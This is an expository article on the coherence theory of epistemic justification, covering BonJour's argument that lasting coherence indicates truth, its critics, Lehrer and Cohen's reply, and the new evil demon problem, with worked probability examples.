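# The coherence theory of justification and whether coherent beliefs are likely to be true

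## The coherence theory of justification and its need for a link to truth

The coherence theory of justification, or coherentism, is a theory in epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief. It holds that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs, and that no belief needs to be justified independently of the others. The view has roots in the British idealism of F. H. Bradley and Bernard Bosanquet and in the work of the philosophers of science Otto Neurath and W. V. Quine. Its best-known defences are by two American philosophers, Laurence BonJour in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) and Keith Lehrer in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). Peter Murphy, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, describes it as a minority position among epistemologists, and BonJour himself had given it up by 1999.

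A coherentist has to explain what it is for beliefs to cohere, which is hard, and also give some reason to think that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. Beliefs can cohere very well and still all be false, like the sentences of a good novel.

### Justification and the regress of reasons

A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold, given the aim of believing what is true. On the traditional account, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. A belief can be true or justified without being both, as examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* show. Someone who believes, on the basis of a horoscope, that the sky is blue has a true but unjustified belief. A physicist in the late 1700s who accepted Newton's mechanics had excellent justification for a theory that Einstein later overturned.

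If justification does not guarantee truth, the natural reason to want it is that it makes truth more likely. BonJour required a theory of justification to come with an argument that people who follow its standards are "at least likely to arrive at truth". Hauptli (2013) quotes the passage in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*.

Coherentism enters as an answer to an old puzzle about reasons. Suppose Lucy knows that she will pass tomorrow's exam. She must have reasons, presumably beliefs about how well she has prepared and how she did in earlier exams. Those beliefs need reasons too, and so do the reasons for them. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* (2005), reduced the puzzle to four propositions:

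1. Some beliefs are justified.
2. A belief has justification only if another belief supplies a reason for it.
3. Only a justified belief can supply such a reason.
4. Reasons never run in a circle: a belief cannot support, even indirectly, the belief that supports it.

Anyone who accepts all four propositions must accept an endless series of justified beliefs, as infinitists do. Sceptics deny the first proposition, foundationalists the second, and coherentists the fourth. A few philosophers deny the third, holding that reasons can end in posits that have no justification. Van Cleve thought foundationalism and coherentism were the leading contenders, and most writers on the subject agree.

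Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these for their justification. In the version that descends from Descartes, the foundations are certain or self-evident. But very little is both certain and informative enough to support everything else a person reasonably believes. BonJour therefore distinguished weaker grades. In moderate foundationalism, the basic beliefs may be mistaken, but they have enough justification by themselves for knowledge. In weak foundationalism, they have only a little, and coherence increases it. The philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of justification to a crossword comes close to weak foundationalism. Experience supplies the clues, each clue gives slight support to an entry, and the rest of the support comes from how the entries interlock.

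Weak foundationalists rely heavily on coherence. Like coherentists, they think it can strengthen a belief, but only coherentists think it can do so when the beliefs have no independent justification.

### Systems first, single beliefs second

The crudest way to deny the fourth proposition is to let reasons run in a circle, so that A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A. This is not promising, because a person who defends C by B, B by A, and A by C has given her critic no reason to accept C, the belief that was in doubt.

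Almost no coherentist has defended this. BonJour answered that the puzzle rests on a mistaken picture in which justification passes down a line from one belief to the next. He proposed that whole systems of beliefs are justified first, and single beliefs through them. Hauptli's *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* lists the four steps: the belief follows, by deduction or a weaker inference, from others in the system; the system as a whole is coherent; the system is therefore justified; and the belief is justified as a member of it. Local questions still get ordinary linear answers (Lucy can cite her revision and stop there), but justification ultimately depends on the whole system.

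On a coherence theory, a belief can't be justified merely by belonging to a coherent system, because then a stray belief that fits nothing else in the system would be justified too. Erik Olsson, an influential critic of coherentism, says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* that a belief surely has to contribute to the system's coherence. The system also can't be everything the person believes. In Murphy's example, a muddle about set theory should not take away someone's justification for believing that she is in pain. So a coherentist needs a way to pick out which other beliefs matter to whether a given belief is justified.

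Some critics reply that the circle has merely grown larger, because the system's justification still comes from circular relations among its beliefs. Coherentists answer by comparing the system to an arch, whose stones hold each other up. But mutual support justifies beliefs if and only if it makes them more likely to be true, and the structure of reasons cannot settle by itself whether it does.

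### Justification and truth under one name

The coherence theory of justification differs from the coherence theory of truth, though the shared name causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the latter as the view that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with a certain set of other propositions, such as those people actually believe. The rival correspondence theory holds that truth is a matter of objective features of the world. A coherence theory of justification concerns only when it is reasonable to believe something, so a person can accept both it and the correspondence theory of truth, as BonJour did and most modern coherentists do.

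The idealist Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that a coherence theory of justification is unstable when combined with the view that truth consists in matching objective facts. On that view, he reasoned, nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs is true, so coherence could not be the test of truth. Since he took coherence to be the test, he concluded that truth must itself be coherence. Nicholas Rescher objected in 1973 that the argument works only if the test has to be infallible. A good test may sometimes give the wrong answer, so we should expect some justified beliefs to be false.

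Rescher's reply seems right, but it requires the coherentist to give an argument that Blanshard did not need. Blanshard took truth to be coherence, so the step from coherence to truth was short. If truth is correspondence, the claim that coherence is a good but fallible test of truth is substantive and has to be argued for.

### Three accounts of coherence

Any argument that coherent beliefs are likely to be true must start from some idea of what coherence is. Coherence requires more than consistency. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday are consistent, but they have nothing to do with one another.

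A. C. Ewing proposed in 1934 that a set of beliefs is coherent if it is consistent and each belief follows logically from the others taken together. The set {A, B, A-and-B} passes, since any two of its members entail the third. Few other sets do. Olsson gives the example of three propositions:

- John was at the crime scene at the time of the robbery.
- John owns a gun of the type the robber used.
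- John deposited a large sum of money in his bank account the next day.

These three claims plainly fit together, and all three would help a detective, but no two of them entail the third. John may own the gun and have made the deposit and still have spent the evening at home.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis replaced entailment with probability in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the source of much of the later debate. On his definition, a set is coherent (his word was "congruent") if each member is more probable given all the rest than it is by itself. John's case now meets this condition. The gun and the deposit together make it more likely that he was at the scene, and his presence there along with the deposit makes it more likely that the gun is his. Lewis's definition includes only the support that each member gets from all the others together. Luc Bovens and Olsson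 asked in 2000 why support among smaller groups within the set should not count as well.

BonJour thought that coherence has several sides, and gave five criteria:

1. A system is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the greater its probabilistic consistency. Believing something and also believing that it is extremely improbable counts against a system, though it involves no contradiction.
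3. Inferential connections between the beliefs increase coherence, in proportion to their number and strength.
4. Division into subsystems with few connections between them reduces it.
5. Unexplained anomalies reduce it.

Explanation contributes a good deal to coherence, because a few principles that explain many different facts tie a system of beliefs together. But BonJour did not think coherence depended only on explanation. For example, if a mouse sits three feet from the foot of a four-foot pole with an owl on top, we can infer from Pythagoras's theorem that the owl is five feet from the mouse. The theorem connects these beliefs without explaining why the owl is there.

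BonJour's list is closer than Ewing's or Lewis's definition to what people ordinarily mean by a coherent view, but it is less definite. One system may have more connections and another fewer anomalies, and BonJour gave no rule for weighing one against the other. The third criterion, taken literally, also favours larger systems, since more beliefs leave room for more connections. Olsson suggests counting connections per belief instead. Later philosophers have tried to replace such lists with formulas that assign a degree of coherence, but they have not agreed on one.

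### Cut off from the world

The first of two traditional objections to all three accounts is the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs can be coherent to any degree without any contact with what the beliefs are about. Moritz Schlick complained that on such a theory a consistent fairy tale would deserve belief. Catherine Elgin made the same point with *Middlemarch*, which is far more coherent than anyone's picture of the real world, though George Eliot's skill best explains its coherence. Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for an epistemology course, describes Magic Feldman, who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs are coherent, so are Magic Feldman's. But Magic Feldman is presumably sitting in a study, convinced that he is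 on a basketball court, and it seems absurd to call his beliefs justified.

Lewis had already written that "no logical relationship, by itself, can ever be sufficient to establish the truth" of a claim about the world. Haack (1992) used the passage as an epigraph to *Coherentism Discomposed*. She agreed with Lewis, and thought that coherentism could not overcome the difficulty of neglecting experience.

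The alternative systems objection starts from the idea that for any coherent system there seem to be others, just as coherent, that contradict it. Lehrer described a simple way to construct one, which is to keep the necessary truths and negate everything else. BonJour could fairly answer that the result usually has little coherence, because coherence requires more than consistency and the negations destroy the inferential connections between beliefs. But the objection does not depend on Lehrer's method, since a skilled novelist or a patient conspiracy theorist could also construct a coherent rival system.

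One reply is to accept that two people with radically different but equally coherent systems may both be justified, each in light of the rest of what she believes. This is plausible as a claim about reasonableness, but it doesn't show that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. Suppose that ten systems are equally coherent and that each is incompatible with the other nine. At most one of them is true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If a system's probability depended only on its coherence, all ten would be equally probable, and none could have a probability above one in ten. If one system is more probable than the others, something besides its coherence must make it so.

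Most coherentists have tried to link coherence to truth by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Lewis spoke of "supposed facts asserted", Rescher of "truth-candidates", and BonJour of "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", those that simply come to a person, as when she looks up and finds herself believing that there is a cat on the mat. A system that has to accommodate a steady supply of such beliefs is much harder to invent than a fairy tale. But if these beliefs have some credibility independently of coherence, the theory is a form of weak foundationalism. If they have none, it is not obvious why their fitting together should be evidence about the world.

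A coherentist could avoid this problem by adopting the coherence theory of truth, or by denying that justification has to make truth likely. Few have wanted to do the first, and the second gives up what made justification worth having. The remaining option is to argue that coherence indicates truth. That argument is about likelihood, so some basic probability theory is useful here.

### Probability in one example

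This example adapts a case from Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), with invented numbers. A father has two children, either of whom may tell him that there is a leak in the bathroom. Each child's statement would be a report, a term that also covers memories and beliefs. The content of a report is the proposition it presents as true, here that there is a leak. Call the content A and the two reports E1 and E2.

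The prior probability of a leak, before anyone speaks, is 0.2. Each child reports a leak with probability 0.6 if there is one and 0.1 if there is none, since children make things up. The posterior probability is the probability of a leak once the father has taken a report into account. It is written P(A | E1) and read "the probability of A given E1".

Bayes's rule connects the two, and is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on A are the probability of A divided by the probability of not-A, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

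posterior odds = prior odds × P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A)

The last fraction is the probability of the report if its content is true, divided by its probability if the content is false. Here it is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 days, 200 have a leak, and the first child reports a leak on 120 of them. The other 800 days have no leak, but the child reports one on 80 of them. The report is therefore true on 120 of the 200 days when the child makes it.

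One proposition raises the probability of another when the second is more probable given the first than it was before. A report has individual credibility if it raises the probability of its content without help from other reports, as when report E1 alone raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.6. A report that is equally likely whether its content is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds of that content unchanged.

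Now the second child reports a leak too. If she noticed it for herself, the father may multiply by 6 again, which raises the odds of a leak from 6:4 to 36:4, a probability of 0.9. He may do this because the reports are conditionally independent. Given that there is a leak, or given that there isn't, one report does not change the probability of the other. The first report does raise the chance that the second child will report a leak, from 0.2 to 0.4, but only because it makes a leak more likely and she tends to notice leaks. If instead she only repeats what her brother says, she would report a leak after he did whether or not there was one. The father then multiplies by 1, and the probability stays at 0.6.

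### Three claims about coherence and truth

With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that philosophers often run together when they say that coherence is linked to truth.

- Coherent beliefs are probably true. Their posterior probability is high, above one half at least and perhaps close to 1.
- More coherent beliefs are more probably true. Of two sets, the more coherent one is likelier to be true as a whole, other things being equal. This is what it means to call coherence truth-conducive.
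- Coherence raises the probability of truth. The beliefs are likelier to be true given that they cohere than they would otherwise be.

The third does not imply the first. Suppose the two children report a snake in the house, with the same reliability as before, but the prior probability of a snake is 0.01. Their agreement multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 36, which gives a probability of about 0.27. A snake is now about 27 times as likely as before, but there is still probably no snake. The first does not imply the third either, since coherent beliefs may be probable because they were nearly certain to begin with, not because they cohere.

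The second claim is comparative and depends heavily on the qualification "other things being equal". Suppose that on another day one child reports a leak and the other reports that the milk has run out, which had a prior probability of 0.4. The children are as reliable as before, and the two events are independent. The probability of the leak again rises to 0.6, that of the missing milk rises to 0.8, and the probability that both reports are true is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The reports do not support each other, yet they are more likely to be true together than the children's matching reports of a snake. This does not refute coherentism, because snakes are rarer than leaks and empty milk bottles, so the comparison was unfair. Specifying exactly what would make it fair is one of the hardest problems in the subject.

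Coherentists have needed different claims about coherence and truth at different points. Olsson (2022), in *Coherentism*, ascribes to them the strong claim that if our beliefs cohere, we can be sure they are mostly true. BonJour defended a more guarded version, limited to systems of beliefs that stay coherent over a long period while continuing to take in new observations. He and Lewis also disagreed about whether agreement among witnesses can make what they report more probable when no single report has any credibility. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) published impossibility theorems against a further claim, that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true, other things being equal.

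## BonJour's argument that lasting coherence indicates truth

BonJour reasoned that we cannot simply decide to have true beliefs, but we can hold beliefs that meet a standard of justification. He therefore required an argument that following the standard leads towards truth, which he called a metajustification. He criticised the foundationalist Roderick Chisholm for offering standards without one.

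He also required that the argument be available, at least in principle, to the believer. He thought that even if some feature of a belief makes it likely to be true, a person who has no idea of this is irresponsible to hold it. He used this requirement against foundationalists, and against reliabilists, who think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But it applies to his own theory as well. Alvin Plantinga explains in *BonJourian Coherentism* (Gifford Archives) that a person must therefore be able to tell that her beliefs are coherent, and also that coherence indicates truth.

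The metajustification cannot rest on empirical evidence, such as a count of the true beliefs in a sample of coherent systems, because it has to show why empirical beliefs deserve trust. BonJour concluded that it must be a priori, meaning that reflection alone can establish its premises. He did not apply coherentism to a priori beliefs. He thought a person can just see that 2 + 1 = 3 has to be true and needs no coherent system to justify believing it. Hauptli quotes Alvin Goldman's complaint that this splits justification in two, when all justified beliefs ought to have something in common.

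### Observation without foundations

If a system of beliefs is to match the world, it must take in information from the world. This is awkward for a coherentist, who holds that only beliefs can justify beliefs. BonJour's solution, which he took from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, was to separate how a belief arises from what justifies it. Someone who looks at a desk may form the cognitively spontaneous belief that there is a red book on it, without inferring it from anything. But her justification for the belief is still an inference, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Slightly simplified, it runs:

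1. She has a spontaneous visual belief, of a familiar kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The conditions are suitable (the light is good, and she hasn't taken any hallucinogenic drugs).
3. Spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in such conditions, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The believer need not go through these steps explicitly, but BonJour required that they be her reason for keeping the belief. The inference isn't available for every spontaneous belief. A man may spontaneously believe that the car that just passed was a Lotus, but have no reason to think he is good at recognising cars.

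The third premise is a generalisation about human eyesight and, like any other generalisation, is justified by its place in the system. The second rests on many ordinary beliefs about the room and the observer. The first, that her belief was spontaneous, is harder to justify because it concerns the observer's own mind. BonJour suggested two signs that a belief is spontaneous. She has no other beliefs from which she could plausibly have inferred it, and it is more specific than inferred conclusions usually are. For example, a chemist may predict a milky-white precipitate, but she sees a particular shade of milky white settling in particular swirls.

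All this assumes that a person knows roughly what she believes. BonJour called this assumption the Doxastic Presumption ("doxastic" means "relating to belief") and offered no justification for it. He claimed only that if a person's grasp of her own system of beliefs is approximately correct, then certain of those beliefs are justified.

Without a further condition, a person could keep a pet theory coherent forever by dismissing every conflicting observation as an illusion. BonJour therefore added what he called the Observation Requirement. A system's beliefs are candidates for empirical justification only if the system contains laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. These must include the introspective beliefs that a person needs in order to notice her other spontaneous beliefs. Someone who satisfies the requirement has to give something up when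 her observations conflict with her theories.

This was BonJour's answer to the isolation objection. The system is not cut off from the world, because the world causes some of its beliefs and its own laws treat those beliefs as reliable. In answer to the alternative systems objection, BonJour counted only systems that somebody actually believes and applies. An invented fairy tale doesn't qualify just because it is coherent and says that its heroine's spontaneous beliefs are reliable. A reader who tried to believe *Middlemarch* would look out of the window and find herself believing that there were parked cars in the street. She would soon have to give up her belief in the novel or stop trusting her eyes, and the second would violate the Observation Requirement.

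### The argument from the long run

BonJour argued that a system of beliefs that remains coherent and fairly stable over a long period, while continuing to satisfy the Observation Requirement, probably corresponds closely to reality. He held that this probability increases with the system's coherence, its stability and the length of the run. He did not claim that a system that is coherent at one moment is likely to be true. Someone might keep her beliefs coherent each day but revise them so often that they were different every week.

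The first of the argument's two premises is that lasting coherence calls for an explanation. New observations keep arriving that could destroy it, and if they arrived by chance, they would soon clash with the rest of the system. According to G. J. Mattey's lecture notes, the believer could then either revise the system heavily and lose its stability, or discount the observations and break the Observation Requirement.

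According to BonJour's second premise, the best explanation of the system's lasting coherence is that the kinds of situations its spontaneous beliefs describe cause those beliefs (red books cause beliefs about red books), and that the system as a whole is approximately true.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a history of coherence can count as evidence. Suppose that once a day a person makes an observation that could conflict with her system of beliefs, and that an observation produced by chance would fit the system with probability 1/2. The probability that 20 chance observations would all fit is (1/2)^20, which is less than one in a million. If her system is roughly true and her eyes are good, each observation might fit with probability 0.99, and all 20 would fit with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The run of 20 fits is therefore more than 800,000 times as likely on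 this hypothesis as on the hypothesis of chance, and a longer run would widen the gap. The degree of coherence plausibly matters too, because a loosely connected system rules out little, so few observations could conflict with it.

Chance is the easiest rival explanation of lasting coherence to dismiss. More ordinary possibilities are that people observe the world correctly but explain it by false theories, or that their whole picture of it is systematically distorted. BonJour thought false theories were unlikely to stay coherent with reliable observations in the long run. A systematically distorted picture would need a structure that matched that of the true one, and he thought it too great a coincidence that this match should last. Marshall Swain objected that the belief systems of unscientific people, and of religious people, seem to be counterexamples. The history of science also contains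 counterexamples, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre and took in observations for well over a thousand years. BonJour could say that it was approximately right about where the planets appear in the sky, but then a system can be approximately true and still be badly wrong about what there is.

### Why not a demon?

Descartes imagined a powerful demon who gives people false beliefs. The demon could make those beliefs coherent, and all 20 observations in the example would then fit with probability 1. That is slightly higher than the 0.82 for a true system, so, as BonJour recognized, the evidence does nothing to rule out the demon. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses depend on their prior probabilities and on how likely each makes the evidence. If the evidence doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, their prior probabilities have to. Any empirical reason for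 preferring one would beg the question, so the prior probabilities must be a priori.

BonJour compared the demon hypothesis to the hypothesis that observations occur by chance and always happen to fit. The chance hypothesis makes the fit certain, but only because it includes one-in-a-million luck, and including that luck in the hypothesis doesn't make it any more probable. BonJour argued that the same is true of the demon. A demon might want to produce any beliefs at all, or none, so he is very unlikely to want exactly those that make up a stable and coherent system, and to go on wanting them.

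BonJour then pointed out that this reasoning threatens his own hypothesis. The world could cause beliefs in countless ways, so it is very unlikely, a priori, that red books would cause beliefs about red books. He accepted that the hypothesis of a true system has a very low prior probability, but gave two reasons for thinking it substantially higher than that of the demon hypothesis. First, he argued, an orderly world of objects in space and time makes some patterns of belief more likely than others, whereas a demon is equally compatible with any pattern. Second, an ordinary world can explain how creatures with accurate spontaneous beliefs could come to exist, through biological and cultural evolution, whereas the demon hypothesis would need a separate explanation of the demon's preferences.

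BonJour roughly allowed that a demon and an ordinary world are equally likely to begin with. If one in a million possible demons wants to produce a lasting coherent system, and one in a thousand ordinary worlds causes mostly accurate beliefs, then accurate beliefs are about a thousand times as probable as deception. If the two figures are swapped, deception is about a thousand times as probable, and nobody has a way to find out the real figures. Plantinga asked how we could tell whether a good God or a deceiving demon was a priori the more probable creator of human beings, unless we could prove that God exists necessarily. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, noted that BonJour was using probability in a novel way. BonJour's argument was unlike a calculation about a deck of cards, and it could not appeal to observed frequencies either.

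William Alston objected to the appeal to evolution. He thought it would be easy to add to the demon hypothesis some reason why the demon prefers to produce the experiences we have. Evolution looks like the better explanation, he argued, only because we have independent evidence for it, and that evidence depends on the senses. BonJour could fairly answer that he was not citing evolution as a known fact, only observing that an ordinary world has the means to produce creatures with accurate beliefs. This shows that such creatures are possible, but the argument requires them to be reasonably probable in an ordinary world, and that is hard to judge without knowing something about how evolution works.

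Plantinga pointed out that BonJour argued only that his hypothesis is more probable than any sceptical rival, which does not show that it is probably true. Suppose that, given a long coherent history, the hypothesis of a true system has probability 0.3 and each of seven sceptical hypotheses has probability 0.1. The hypothesis of a true system is three times as probable as any rival, but it is still probably false. Hauptli adds an explanation that BonJour did not discuss. The idealist George Berkeley held that only minds and their ideas exist, and that God gives us our ideas in an orderly way. A constant God would also explain why our beliefs remain coherent.

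BonJour's rejection of the demon hypothesis seems to be the weakest part of his argument. He gave a good reason to reject chance as an explanation of lasting coherence, but his reasons for rejecting the demon are little more than a judgement about which explanation seems less contrived.

### How much of the work coherence does

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued against BonJour's theory that making beliefs more coherent often makes them less likely to be true. Olsson (2002) retells their detective story in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* A detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness places him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that the witness mistook Dunnit's identical twin for him. Her beliefs are now more coherent, but they are less likely to all be true because she has added one that could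 be false.

Charles Cross replied, in *Coherence and Truth Conducive Justification* (1999), that this does not count against BonJour, whose claim he reads as being about coherence, stability and length of history together. The detective's beliefs before and after she hears of the twin differ in coherence, but neither set has been through a long run of observation, so the story does not test that claim.

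Cross's reading is faithful to the thesis as BonJour stated it, but it raises the question of which condition in the thesis indicates truth. Olsson suspects it is the Observation Requirement. The example of the 20 observations partly supports him, since what counted there was that each observation might have gone wrong. *Middlemarch* has been coherent and stable for a century and a half without becoming any more likely to be true. But observations can test a system only if they can conflict with something in it, and the connections among beliefs make such conflict possible. Coherence appears to matter in BonJour's argument because it allows observation to test the system.

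The example also assumed that the person's eyes were good. If her observations would have been the same whether or not her system was true, their fitting it would be no evidence for it. BonJour did not want to assume reliability at the start, since he wanted the credibility of spontaneous beliefs to be a result of the argument. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads him as asking what coherence shows about a person who doesn't know how reliable she is. One way to make this precise is to suppose that she is as likely to have reliable belief-forming processes as unreliable ones. This is more favourable to BonJour than starting from beliefs that are no evidence for their own truth. He needs a starting point of this more favourable kind, although he thought that agreement could give credibility to witnesses who had none.

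### Knowing one's own system

If long-run coherence indicates truth, a person can use this fact only if she knows that her own system of beliefs is coherent over the long run. By BonJour's own rule, she needs a reason to think that it is.

To know that her beliefs are coherent, a believer would first have to know that they are consistent, since BonJour made consistency a condition of coherence. Even experts can miss a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic and did not notice that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell told him. It is also doubtful whether justified beliefs have to be consistent. A careful author may reasonably believe each sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains at least one mistake. Jonathan Kvanvig, a coherentist who does not regard the standard objections to the theory as decisive, argues in *Coherentism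 and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs* that such cases are its most pressing difficulty.

To use BonJour's argument, a person would also have to know that her system has been coherent for a long time, which is an empirical belief about the past. Plantinga thought this created a dilemma for BonJour. If memory can justify the belief directly, coherentism is false of memory. If the belief is justified in the same way as other empirical beliefs, she has to use the argument from long-run coherence to support one of its own premises.

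Plantinga doubted that knowledge requires coherence over the long run. In one of his cases, scientists from Alpha Centauri capture someone and manipulate her beliefs for a year, so that they have hardly any coherence. They then return her to earth and restore her to normal. Surely she can then know that she sees a sheep, even if she dies two days later, before her new beliefs have a long history.

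The Doxastic Presumption, that a person's view of her own beliefs is roughly right, raises a similar difficulty. BonJour thought that nobody could object to his asking what would follow if it were true. Plantinga replied that this confuses truth with justification, because an argument gives a person no justification for its conclusion if she has none for its premises, even if they are true. Beliefs about one's own beliefs are empirical, so on BonJour's theory they need reasons, and the Presumption supplies none. If Plantinga is right, the theory implies that no one has any justified empirical beliefs. BonJour could avoid this by allowing that some beliefs about one's own mind are justified without reasons, but then he would be a foundationalist.

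### BonJour's change of view

Haack found an ambiguity in the Observation Requirement. A system must contain laws that attribute reliability to spontaneous beliefs, but BonJour's wording leaves it unclear whether the system must contain any spontaneous beliefs. If the person only has to believe that she has them and that they are reliable, the theory is purely coherentist, but she may be wrong, and her system may receive no input from the world. If she must really have them, the world does affect her system, but her justification then depends on how her beliefs arose as well as on how they are related to each other, so the theory is no longer coherentist. When BonJour introduced the requirement, he wrote that it guarantees "at least apparent" input from the world, but he dropped the qualification 28 pages later, when he used the requirement in the metajustification.

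Plantinga's example of a mountain climber illustrates the problem. A burst of radiation leaves the climber's beliefs fixed, and he goes on believing that he is sitting on a ledge with a hawk circling below him, even after his friends take him to the opera. Plantinga stipulates that other beliefs, such as some about the geography of China, still come to him spontaneously. His beliefs are as coherent as ever and he satisfies the requirement, but his experience at the opera makes no difference to what he believes. So the spontaneous beliefs must also be responses to experience.

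BonJour published replies to his critics in 1989, and Olsson counts them among the later works in which he gradually moved away from coherentism. He explicitly gave up the view, and explained why, in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour 1997), a discussion of Haack's book. He now agreed that a coherentist can build a semblance of observation into a theory but cannot guarantee real observation. This revives the alternative systems objection. He had answered it by arguing that an invented system would not stay coherent if someone really applied it, because the expected spontaneous beliefs would not occur. But according to a coherence theory, a person can check whether they occur only by checking that her belief that they do fits her other beliefs, and in a well-written fairy tale it does. To do more, she would need an awareness of her own mind that did not get its authority from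 coherence. BonJour wrote that he had "somehow managed not to see" this problem.

The admission led him back towards foundationalism, which he had rejected in 1985 by arguing that experience cannot justify beliefs on its own. If an experience does not represent the world as being a certain way, it cannot be a reason for a belief about the world. If it does, the person needs a reason to think that it represents the world correctly. By 1997 he thought this conclusion was mistaken and led only to scepticism. He wrote that when he looked out at a room, the patterns of colour and shape themselves seemed to give him his main reason for believing that there were people in front of him, though he admitted that he could not yet explain how. In 1999 he offered a partial explanation and defended foundationalism. He argued that anyone who has a conscious experience is already aware of its content, and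 that this awareness needs no justification but can justify a belief that describes the experience.

BonJour still expected coherence to be a major part of the correct theory, but he found the logic by which coherence strengthens basic beliefs in weak foundationalism "more than a little obscure". Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, thought weak foundationalism made no sense. If someone's other beliefs about dogs help to justify her belief that there is a dog in the room, it seems arbitrary to ignore them when we ask about that belief's initial justification. A weak foundationalist can reply that a belief may get support from both experience and other beliefs, and that it is reasonable to ask how much comes from experience alone. In Haack's own comparison with a crossword, a clue gives some support to an entry before anyone has looked at the entries that cross it.

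## Lehrer and Cohen's link between justification and truth

BonJour tried to show that a deceiving demon is an improbable explanation of our beliefs. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) looked for a link between justification and truth that would hold even for the demon's victims. They placed this link in what a person accepts about her own reliability. According to a note to the paper, its criticisms, including those of the coherence theory, are Stewart Cohen's, and the defence of the theory is Keith Lehrer's.

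Lehrer and Cohen started from the puzzle of how justification can be connected to truth if justified beliefs can be false. One connection is trivial. Believing something is believing that it is true, so being justified in believing it is being justified in believing that it is true. But most philosophers want a stronger connection, because they take truth to be the aim of justification.

On the strongest view, whatever justifies a belief logically guarantees that it is true. Descartes's demon shows that hardly any beliefs meet this standard. On a weaker view, which Lehrer and Cohen tentatively attributed to Fred Dretske and David Armstrong, the laws of nature provide the guarantee. Lehrer and Cohen doubted that there were enough such laws to cover everything we know. They concluded that a justified belief may be false, however careful the believer has been. Something weaker than a guarantee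 must then connect justification with truth.

### The demon argument against reliabilism

Reliabilists such as Goldman can easily explain the link between justification and truth, because they hold that justified beliefs come from processes, such as seeing or remembering, that tend to produce true beliefs. The mere possibility of a deceiving demon does not threaten this view, because our eyes may be reliable even though a demon could have made them unreliable.

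Lehrer and Cohen objected to reliabilism by imagining that, unknown to us, a demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable. Reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified. But our experiences and reasoning would be the same as if these processes were reliable, so we would seem to be just as well justified. They argued that to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well a person has pursued the truth, so if she has good reason to trust her eyes, an improbable mishap she knows nothing about does not take her justification away.

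Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, gives a modern version. Norma is walking round a park, and her eyes are working well. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her. Of 100 things that Norma believes about her surroundings, perhaps 95 are true, and of the same 100 beliefs in Vicki's mind, hardly any are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* reduces the argument to three steps, which in terms of this case are:

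1. Vicki is no less justified in her beliefs than Norma is in hers.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is not reliable.

Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. Descartes used his demon to question whether anyone knows anything, but here we assume that Norma's beliefs are justified and ask whether Vicki's are too. Graham credits the problem to Cohen, who discovered it as a graduate student at the University of Arizona and developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984).

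The argument helps coherentists against reliabilists, since Vicki's beliefs are as coherent as Norma's and so can be equally justified under a coherence theory. But it also creates a difficulty for coherentists who hope to show that justified beliefs are mostly true, because if the argument is right, Vicki's beliefs are justified even though nearly all of them are false.

### How reliabilists reply

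Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham mentions Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor, who think that justification is supposed to be a good route to truth and that Vicki lacks one. Such reliabilists usually allow that she is rational. Cohen had argued in 1984 that if a belief is appropriate to the evidence, the believer "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we often excuse people who do wrong through blameless ignorance. For example, a traveller who takes someone else's suitcase because it looks identical to her own has a good excuse, but she still has the wrong suitcase. In a later exchange with Timothy Williamson, Cohen and Comesaña answered that anyone who distinguishes rational beliefs from justified ones needs to explain the difference.

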